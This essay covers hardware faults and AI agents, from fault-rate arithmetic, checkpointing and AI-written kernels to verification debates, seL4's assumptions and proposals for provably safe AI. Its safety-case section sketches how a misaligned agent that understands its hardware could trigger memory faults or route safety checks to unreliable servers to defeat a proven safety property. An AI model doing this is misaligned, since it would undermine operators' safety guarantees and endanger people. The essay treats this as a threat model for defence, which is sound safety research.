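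The effort of applying the rule exactly can outweigh the benefit. Xiang and Poh (2013), in *Time-Critical Dynamic Decision Making*, consider a doctor treating a cardiac arrest, who could use a detailed model of the patient or a simpler one that leaves out brain damage. They score each model by the expected utility of its best decision minus a penalty for the computation it requires, then call this approach intractable. One obvious difficulty is that the doctor would have to solve every model to compare them. They instead propose storing a set of ready-made models, deciding how long to compute, and using the best model that fits the time. An agent can use a measured fault rate as a ready-made model of its hardware.

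### How scale changes the answer

At Meta's rate of one faulty device per thousand, a job on N devices has a 1 − 0.999^N chance of including at least one faulty device.

| Devices | Chance of at least one faulty device |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

Suppose a month-long job costs $2,000 per device, a screening test costs $10 per device, and a single faulty device ruins the whole job. On a one-device job, the test prevents an expected loss of at most $2, so the agent should skip it. On a 100-device job, the expected loss is about $19,000, and testing every device costs $1,000. A perfect test pays for itself on jobs with at least six devices, and a test that catches only 30% of faulty devices pays for itself on jobs with at least 17. These figures assume that faults are independent; if faulty devices cluster in a few servers, a medium-sized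 job has a better chance of avoiding them all.

Failures that stop a job also become more frequent as the job uses more GPUs. Llama 3's training on about 16,000 GPUs stopped unexpectedly every 3.1 hours on average, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). *SPARe* (2026) reports that in measurements on jobs with more than 32 GPUs, the time between failures is inversely proportional to the number of GPUs. If Llama 3's failure rate scaled this way, a job on 100,000 GPUs would fail about every half hour, and one on 480 GPUs about every 106 hours.

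*From Detection to Recovery* (Lablup, 2026) analyses a cluster of 504 Nvidia GPUs. The cluster's main job, training a language model on 480 of them, ended abnormally every 56 hours, about twice as often as expected from the Llama 3 figure. An agent should therefore rely on its own cluster's record over a published rate once it has seen enough failures.

### Decisions that need only a fault rate

A long computation saves its progress at intervals so that it can resume after a failure. Saving too often wastes time, and saving too seldom loses more work. If each save takes δ and the saves are T apart, saving uses a fraction δ/T of the time. A failure destroys half an interval of work on average. If M is the mean time between failures, lost work therefore uses T/(2M). The total is smallest when the two costs are equal, which gives the formula that Young published in 1974:

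T = √(2δM)

If each save takes five minutes and failures come three hours apart, the agent should save every √(2 × 5 × 180) ≈ 42 minutes. Saving and lost work then take up about 24% of its time. Saving every 20 minutes would raise this to 31%, and saving every two hours would raise it to 38%.

The planner needs only a rough estimate of the fault rate. Because of the square root, an agent that overestimates M by a factor of four saves half as often as it should, which increases the total time lost by only a quarter. On Lablup's cluster, a save took about 18 seconds, so the best interval was 45 minutes. The engineers saved every 133.5 minutes during most of the training, and by the formula they lost 2.2% of that time instead of 1.3%. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) derives the same rule for training the language model Ling-1T, which was saved every 48 minutes.

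The formula leaves out the time a restart takes. Loading the saved state on Lablup's cluster took a median of 31 minutes. If a job on 100,000 GPUs took as long to load its saved state and failed at random every 30 minutes on average, about 64% of restarts would fail before training resumed. *SPARe* treats this as a separate case, in which the planner should maximize the share of time the system is running. It also adds redundancy to make full restarts rarer.

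Young's formula also assumes that the agent notices each failure at once. Meta warns that by the time silent corruption becomes visible, restarting may no longer help. Recent saves may contain wrong numbers, so the agent should keep some older ones.

An agent also needs only a fault rate to evaluate majority voting among three independent machines. Voting reduces an error rate of ε to 3ε² − 2ε³ by von Neumann's formula, so one error in 1,000 becomes about three in a million. If each extra run costs $1, running all three machines is worthwhile when a wrong answer would cost more than about $2,006. Running two machines and using the third only if they disagree, which happens about once in 500 times, gives the same protection and lowers that threshold to about $1,005. Neither arrangement protects against common-mode failures, in which a shared cause makes several machines fail in the same way.

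### Decisions that need more than a rate

Some faults, like the Pentium's, occur only with certain numbers, and Meta adds that faults also depend on a device's voltage, clock frequency, temperature and age. An agent that knows only a fault rate treats every machine, input and plan alike. One of Meta's methods identifies the layers of a model that errors harm most easily and runs them on more resilient hardware. To plan this, an agent must know where errors do the most damage as well as how often they occur.

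To choose machines, a planner also needs a record of each one's reliability. On Lablup's cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times a server was left out of a large job. Operators held many of these servers back because they suspected slow performance, so the count does not measure confirmed defects. But one server also had three of the ten GPU failures that Lablup could locate precisely. An agent that assumed all servers were equally reliable would keep assigning jobs to it.

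Warning signs are harder to use. Lablup searched 751 measurements and found none that consistently stood out before or during different kinds of failure. One GPU replaced 254 defective memory rows with spares over about 55 days without raising an error. Nvidia advises operators to ignore such corrected errors, but the server eventually stopped recognizing the GPU.

An agent's own plans can change the fault rate by heating the hardware. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) reports that training jobs warmed a server room by about 5 °C and that overheated GPUs produced errors in memory and in the links between GPUs. Suppose that running the GPUs 5% faster halves the time between failures from three hours to 90 minutes. If each save takes five minutes, the smallest achievable share of time lost to saves and failures rises from 24% to 33%, so the faster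 setting completes about 8% less work. An agent that treated the failure rate as fixed would still choose the faster setting.

Heat and power limit performance even when nothing fails. Midday temperatures changed Llama 3's training speed by 1–2%, and tens of thousands of GPUs could raise or lower their power draw at once. A planner scheduling such a job has to consider the building's electricity supply, which a description of the program would not include.

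### Writing code and circuits for particular hardware

Bennett (2024), in *Are Biological Systems More Intelligent Than Artificial Intelligence?*, observes that programming at a lower layer, such as in C instead of Python, gives more room to optimize and to make mistakes. Most current AI systems treat the layers below their software as fixed while they run. Information about those layers is useless to an agent that can't act on it, but an agent whose task is to write fast code can use it.

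*KernelGenBench* (Zang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on writing kernels, the small programs that run individual operations on an AI chip. The systems wrote 110 kernels for each of six hardware platforms in Triton, a language designed to work on different chips. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, wrote correct kernels for 92% of the operations on an Nvidia GPU and 89% on an unnamed platform. But its correct kernels ran at 0.86 times the speed of existing code on the Nvidia GPU and 0.18 times on the unnamed platform. AutoKernel, another system, running GLM-5.0, fell from 87% correct on Nvidia to 25% on chips from Iluvatar CoreX.

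These agents therefore still had to learn about the chip, even though they wrote in a portable language. However, many failures came from the software just above the hardware, so the agents often needed to look only as far down as the compiler. One platform's compiler repeatedly rejected code that mixed 32-bit and 64-bit integers, and another's sometimes hung or crashed.

Extra detail also required more text and time, which is the c in the rule for changing levels. Claude Code used between 1.27 and 2.06 times as much text on the other five platforms as on Nvidia, and took up to twice as long.

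Agents can learn what they need by timing their code, without a theory of why one version is faster. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes a system in which language models propose changes to a program, an evaluator compiles and scores each version, and the models then build on the best correct versions. In *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation*, Shui, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents measurements from a profiler, which records how a program uses the chip. Kernels written with directions from human experts still outperformed those the agents produced alone.

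AI systems now improve the chips too. OpenAI announced in November 2026 that its models had optimized circuits in Jalapeño, its first custom chip for running AI models. The changes reduced the area of logic cells by about 13% in the chip's vector units and 10% in its matrix units, according to *AI开始优化自己的“大脑”* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Tests on the manufactured chip confirmed the improvements. In AMD's leading GPU, the models improved a combined measure of power, performance and area by up to 14% in some blocks, and AMD included some of the changes in designs it sent for manufacturing.

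Even this work relies on simplified descriptions of the physics. OpenAI's models rewrote AMD's circuits in SystemVerilog, a language that describes registers and logic instead of electric fields. A designer still has to consider some physical quantities, because a faster circuit may take up more of the chip. In *EvolVE* (2026), a language-model search reduced one design's delay by 12% without using more area, but speeding up another enlarged it from about 24,000 to 29,000 square micrometres. An agent that counted only clock cycles would have missed that increase in area.

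### Leaks missing from the agent's models

To apply the rule for changing levels, an agent must estimate p before it has looked, so its estimate leaves out any leak it doesn't know about. An agent certain that memory never changes by itself sets p to zero for every memory test and sees no value in running one, even if the test takes no effort. The rule works for risks the agent already knows about, but it can keep the agent from discovering others.

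More careful reasoning about what to compute does not solve this. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) points out that choosing computations optimally itself takes a lot of computation, which calls for another, higher-level reasoner. Practical agents therefore often consider only the immediate benefit of the next computation, which can make them stop too early. Suppose an agent would replace a machine only after two failed tests. The first test alone can't change its decision, so a short-sighted agent never runs it.

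One remedy is to investigate any event that the abstract model can't explain. Demski and Garrabrant note that a contradiction between levels may be harmless, since the coarser model is only approximate, or may show that one of the models needs revision. Meta's Hardware Sentinel applies this idea by looking for errors raised by ordinary programs that concentrate on particular processor cores. Meta reports that it outperforms test-based methods by 41%.

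*The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) describes a ByteDance system that monitors training for fivefold jumps in the loss or the gradients. Over three months on 9,600 GPUs, ByteDance recorded 5,948 failures that raised no explicit error. The system's alarm goes off only after a fault has affected training, and it misses faults that leave the loss looking normal.

Small random audits can find faults that produce no visible symptom. Suppose an agent repeats a randomly chosen 1% of its calculations on another machine. Each wrong answer has a 1% chance of being caught, so a recurring defect causes about 100 wrong answers on average before the agent detects it. That average is the same whether the defect spoils every answer or one in a million, so the agent can choose the size of the audit without knowing how often the defect causes errors. Meta describes a similar method for training, in which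 spare machines repeat randomly chosen steps and training halts if the results differ.

Audits also provide evidence about p. If 3,000 random checks find no mismatch, the error rate is probably below one in 1,000. That many checks cannot establish a rate as low as one in a billion, and an audit that covers 1% of the work misses 99% of one-off errors.

Small audits also miss problems that appear only at full scale. Lablup's cluster passed its early tests on two to four servers, but on 60 servers, loading the training data took more than eight hours. The program was designed to read large continuous blocks, but the storage system received many small scattered requests. Each server's traffic looked normal alone. Engineers from five organizations compared their measurements and reduced the loading time to under eight minutes.

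Spare servers help even when nobody knows what went wrong. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports a training run on 60 servers with four spares, one of which was swapped in after each hardware failure. If each server is down 2% of the time, independently of the others, a job that needs 60 has a 3.8% chance of a shortage with three spares and 0.9% with four. Lablup's cluster had three spares, but operators often filled those places with servers they distrusted. If three servers are permanently unusable, the chance of a shortage with three spares rises from 3.8% to 70%.

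## Safety arguments that assume the program runs as written

Spare servers and random audits help an agent get its work done. The people who let it act also want assurance that it won't cause serious harm, and they often reason in three steps:

1. The program has a safety property S.
2. The hardware runs the program.
3. Therefore the physical system has S.

Suppose the warehouse agent also controls the loading dock, and S is that the dock door never closes on a person. The program reads a sensor before every closing command, and an engineer proves that no path through the code skips this check. That proof supports the first step. The second step, the hardware premise, is a claim about a physical object, so studying the code alone cannot establish it.

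S does not require perfect hardware. A flipped bit that changes a count of 42 crates to 58 departs from the program, but it doesn't move the door. The conclusion holds as long as no fault that can occur makes the door close on someone. Engineers can sometimes ensure this without improving the computer, for example by fitting a mechanical edge that reverses the door whenever it touches something.

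### The debate over program verification

Program verification is the attempt to prove that a program does what its specification requires. Tony Hoare, one of the field's founders, called programming "an exact science" because all the consequences of running a program could, in principle, be deduced from its text. The philosopher James Fetzer attacked this idea in his 1988 article "Program Verification: The Very Idea". He argued that people can prove things conclusively about algorithms because algorithms are abstract, but can learn how a running computer behaves only from experience because it is a system of physical causes.

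Ten computer scientists responded with a letter, *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989), that called the article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". They objected that nobody in the field claimed to offer an absolute guarantee about programs running on hardware, and that researchers had already applied formal methods to compilers, operating systems and hardware. In a reply printed with the letter, Fetzer argued that those compilers and operating systems are also physical things, so "absolute" verification, which is conclusive, does not apply to them, and "relative" verification, which does apply, is never conclusive. He denied having called verification useless, and said that nobody should pursue it in the false belief that it can guarantee a program's performance.

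The logician Jon Barwise reviewed the quarrel for mathematicians in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989). He describes a calmer reply by Bevier, Smith and Young, who argued that a physical logic gate is so close to its mathematical counterpart that Fetzer's objections hardly matter. The error rates that Kish calculated support their argument for a working gate. But the argument does not cover a defective gate, and the Facebook processor that computed 1.1 to the power 53 as 0 had at least one defect that its mathematical description left out.

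Barwise thought people on both sides tended to confuse a mathematical model with the thing it models, a mistake he called the "Fallacy of Identification". Theorems about programs are theorems about a model of a computer. They apply to a real computer only as far as the model fits it, and usually nobody can prove that it fits. The same is true of all applied mathematics, including predictions of satellite orbits. Barwise also thought computers were better understood than most things people model, so a genuine proof was usually good evidence that the program would work.

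Even Hoare's position was ambiguous in this way. Richard Dudley, a mathematician at MIT, pointed out that Barwise had left out the words "in any given environment" when quoting Hoare. Barwise answered that the missing words did not settle the matter, because "environment" could mean either a computer's physical surroundings or a mathematical description of them.

*Fetzer* (Ladkin, 2019), a message to a system safety mailing list, refutes the claim that verification is impossible. If a specification is true whatever happens, a one-step proof shows that any running program satisfies it. Such a specification rules nothing out, but once a specification forbids some behaviour, a broken machine might behave that way, so the proof needs an assumption about the machine. Fetzer was therefore right that the hardware premise is empirical, but as his critics pointed out, an empirical premise can be very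 well supported, and a proof is worth having because it removes other ways to fail.

Barwise was more worried about a problem he credits to the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, who wrote *The Limits of Correctness* in 1985. A program also depends on a model of the world around the computer, including its users, which is much harder to get right than a model of the computer. The engineer at the loading dock proved that no closing command follows a sensor reading of "occupied". If someone crouches below the sensor's beam, the door will close on them even if the program and the hardware work perfectly. The proof covered only sensor readings, but the engineer's conclusion was about people, and better hardware cannot close that gap.

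### What the seL4 proof assumes

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart. In 2009 its developers completed a computer-checked proof that its code, written in the language C, does exactly what its specification describes. The abstract of the original paper, *seL4*, stated that the proof assumed a correct compiler, assembly code, hardware and boot code. The project now publishes a longer list in *What the Proofs Assume*:

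| Part of the system | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Hardware | It behaves as the formal model predicts, stays within its operating conditions, and nobody has tampered with it |
| Assembly code | About 340 lines on ARM processors, mainly for entering and leaving the kernel, are correct |
| Caches and address translation | The assembly code manages them correctly, and they don't change what the kernel does |
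| Boot code | About 1,200 lines load the kernel and put it into a correct starting state |
| Devices with direct access to memory | They are absent or do not overwrite the kernel |
| Side channels (for secrecy only) | The model includes every way in which information can escape |

The developers know that the assumption about side channels is false. Their secrecy proof therefore covers only the channels in the model, which do not include timing. They also warn that the part of the proof about how the kernel's own memory accesses work relies on a manually written list of conditions that might be incomplete.

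In an older version of the list, Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, required the hardware to work "according to specification". The new wording refers to the formal model, which is more exact because the proof depends on that model. A chip can meet its manufacturer's specification and still have effects that the model leaves out.

The developers have since proved some of what they once assumed. On several types of processor, an automatic tool verifies that the machine code matches the C code, so users no longer have to trust the compiler. The developers also proved an earlier version of the boot code correct, down to a precise, executable specification. Address translation is harder to include because the processor stores recent translations, so in a faithful model even a simple read would change the state of the machine. The developers think they could in theory eliminate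 every assumption on the list in its present form, but that some assumptions about the physical world will always remain. For example, the proof's predictions no longer apply if a cosmic ray changes the kernel's memory.

The seL4 project reports no functional defects in about 10,000 lines of verified code in more than 15 years. Over the same period, people found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel, including code that depended on assumptions about the hardware and the compiler. This suggests that after a good proof, engineers should look for problems mainly in the proof's assumptions. The defects were software mistakes about how the hardware works, so they do not measure how often the hardware itself fails.

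### Proposals for AI with proofs of safety

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes three components for providing guarantees of this kind for AI systems. A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The result may be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

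The world model has to include every effect that matters to the specification, so it must include the hardware wherever a fault could cause harm. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have compromised formally verified systems through the physical properties of their hardware. They also recommend monitoring the running system and switching to a trustworthy backup if observations contradict the world model.

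They give a simple formula for an imperfect world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof shows that the AI is safe for n steps according to the model, then the AI is really safe for all n steps with probability at least:

(1 − ε)^n

If ε is one in a million, the formula gives 99% for 10,000 steps but only 37% for a million. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest approving an AI for a limited period and verifying it again before it continues. The formula is valid only if ε is a true upper bound at every step. If the AI's own actions can make the model wrong, ε has to hold even for the most damaging actions the proof allows.

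In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) want the guarantees to extend down to the hardware. They imagine chips that run a program only if it comes with a proof that it follows certain rules. An AI could write both the program and the proof, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. One existing checker has only 300 lines of code. They argue that no AI, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible.

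That is true inside the mathematical model, but applying it directly to a physical chip would be Barwise's fallacy. Tegmark and Omohundro recognize the difficulty in their list of unsolved problems. One problem is to limit the error that arises when engineers treat a physical device as a computation. Another is to prove that a chip's sensors would detect every physically possible attack in time for the chip to erase its secret keys. They add that an attacker might trigger this defence to disable the chip.

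Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that such guarantees are achievable soon. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but their proof did not cover a short circuit or a defective transistor. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributed about 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate only from 50% to 40%. Dickson also asks how anyone can know that a physical machine matches the one the proof describes. A buyer would need intensive and continuous inspection to confirm that every wire matches the design and that nobody added a hidden circuit.

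Supporters answer that they do not need certainty. Martinez Suñe points out that the approach aims for a measurable level of risk, not zero failures. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) adds that a world model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature itself. Theorists call such a model a sound overapproximation.

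Research on computer memory shows both the strength and the weakness of this answer. Berger and Naseredini's theorem about guard rows uses a model of this kind, which needs only a limit on how far a disturbance reaches. ColumnDisturb showed that a limit of a few rows was too small. A sound overapproximation can allow for unknown quantities, but whoever builds it still has to know which kinds of effect to include.

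Zac Hatfield-Dodds, another critic, commented on Ammann's post that monitoring a running system is an excellent idea but would be "entirely pointless" if people really had a guarantee. This objection is weak, because the guarantee depends on the world model and monitoring tests that model. Hatfield-Dodds is more persuasive in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, arguing that some proposals, such as proving that a strand of DNA is harmless, would require far more biological knowledge than anyone has. Hardware is much easier, since people design chips to behave predictably and can test millions of them.

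Since then, proving theorems about programs has become easier, but supporting the hardware premise has not to the same degree. Dickson had expected AI to help with proofs sooner than with physical models. In November 2026, the Lean and Mathlib communities verified a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis that AI had helped produce. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists "verification chains from the hardware level upward" as a research goal.

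Herrmann and colleagues built a prototype called HammerWatch to check the hardware premise while a machine is running. It collects memory-error reports and warnings about unusually frequent memory accesses. A tamper-resistant chip protects this record, and a separate computer uses it to assess whether the machine is still trustworthy. In tests on 20,000 simulated patterns of memory access, the prototype reliably distinguished attacks from normal use. It covers only one kind of leak, and it relies on the chip being uncompromised.

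### The arithmetic of a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. If a proof rules out harm whenever the hardware runs the program correctly, only the remaining cases contribute to the risk:

P(harm) = P(unfaithful execution) × P(harm | unfaithful execution)

This is Ord and colleagues' formula for flawed arguments, with one of its two terms equal to zero. Suppose the dock computer has a 10^−4 chance per year of departing from its program, and 1% of such departures would close the door on someone. The risk is then 10^−4 × 10^−2 = 10^−6, or one in a million per year. A company with 10,000 such docks would have about a 1% chance per year of at least one accident.

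Both inputs need evidence. At the rate ByteDance measured during training, a single GPU has about a 0.5% chance of an incident per year, nearly 50 times the figure in the example. A designer who wants to claim 10^−4 might therefore have to run the program on two machines and compare the results. The 1% figure might come from injecting random faults into a test system and counting how many move the door.

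Multiplying the two numbers is valid for faults caused by cosmic rays and worn transistors, which occur regardless of what the program is doing. It fails if the system can influence either number.

The system may be able to cause the fault itself. The proof of S covers the commands that the program sends to the door, but not how it reads memory. A program can therefore satisfy S on the abstract machine while reading memory in a legal pattern that causes faults in the real machine, as in Rowhammer. The rate of 10^−4 came from machines running ordinary programs, so it does not apply to a program that triggers faults.

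The system may also affect how often a fault causes harm. Suppose the agent assigns its own work to servers and gives the door checks to the least reliable server because it is usually free. The overall fault rate stays the same, but more of the faults affect the door. If the share of harmful faults rose from 1% to 100%, the risk would rise a hundredfold, to 10^−4 per year.

Neither case requires a hostile agent. A search for faster programs can select one that happens to stress the memory, and a scheduler can choose a bad server to save money. But an agent that pursued a goal its designers did not intend, and understood its hardware, could cause harmful faults much more reliably than chance would. Let d be the probability per year that the system directs a fault in this way, and s the probability that it succeeds. The risk becomes approximately:

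P(harm) ≈ 10^−6 + d × s

If d is one in a thousand and s is one in ten, the second term is 10^−4, a hundred times the first. To keep the total close to 10^−6 with the same s, the designers would need evidence that d is well below one in 100,000. Years of counting random faults would not provide that evidence, because the counts don't measure what the agent would try to do.

Redundancy has the same limitation. If two dock computers each had a 10^−4 chance of a fault in a given year and failed independently, the chance of both having one that year would be 10^−8. But if both run the same program on the same type of chip, a series of operations that disturbs one may also disturb the other. Tegmark and Omohundro include this among their unsolved problems. They want a theory for parts under attack similar to von Neumann's, which showed how to build reliable machines from parts that fail at random.

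Engineers can extend S so that the proof covers some directed faults. For example, the specification could limit how often a program may open any row of memory between refreshes, and the verifier could check that limit along with the rule about the door. A memory controller could also enforce the limit, whatever the program does. Both methods require a fault model that describes the danger, so neither protects against a leak nobody has discovered.

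### Who has to model the hardware

The people who make the safety argument rely on a premise about the hardware, so they, rather than the agent, need a fault model. The argument would still work if the dock agent treated its computer as a perfect abstract machine, provided its designers had measured the fault rate, limited the program's use of memory and fitted a door that reverses on contact. If the designers knew nothing about the hardware, a well-informed agent would not fix their argument, because they would have to trust the agent's own reports.

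A good hardware model can make an agent safer by helping it notice errors, avoid operations that cause faults and move important work off a failing machine. But it can also make directed faults easier to cause. Suppose a hardware model lets the dock agent catch 90% of harmful random faults, which lowers that part of the risk from 10^−6 to 10^−7 per year. If the same knowledge raises d × s by more than the 9 × 10^−7 saved, the agent is more dangerous overall.

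Whether the knowledge strengthens the argument therefore depends on how much independent evidence there is about the agent's goals. If strong evidence shows that the agent wants to keep the door safe, d is tiny and knowing about faults helps. But people often ask for a proof because they lack such evidence. They should then be careful about giving the agent detailed measurements of its own machine, because these could increase s.

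Keeping an agent ignorant of its hardware, however, is not a dependable safeguard. Training text covers hardware faults, and an agent that writes fast code has to learn how its chip behaves. Developers making a cautious safety case would assume the agent understands its hardware and put the important protections where it cannot change them, such as in the memory controller or a separate device that approves each door command. The agent can still use a simple fault model to report suspicious results.

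Dividing the work among companies also lets each one leave protection to another. In a post for SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects, the Columbia University computer scientist Simha Sethumadhavan discusses the hidden traces that agents leave in computer systems. The company that provides the model can expect the deployer to isolate the model's effects, the deployer can rely on the operating system, and the chip maker can tell software developers to keep sensitive programs apart. Users bear the combined risk but are usually the least able to inspect these layers. About eight years after researchers disclosed Spectre, the industry has still not completely fixed that class of leaks, partly because the known solutions slow computers down or require several companies to cooperate. An agent's safety case could address this division of responsibility by naming, for each assumption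 about the hardware, the organization that tested it and the test conditions.
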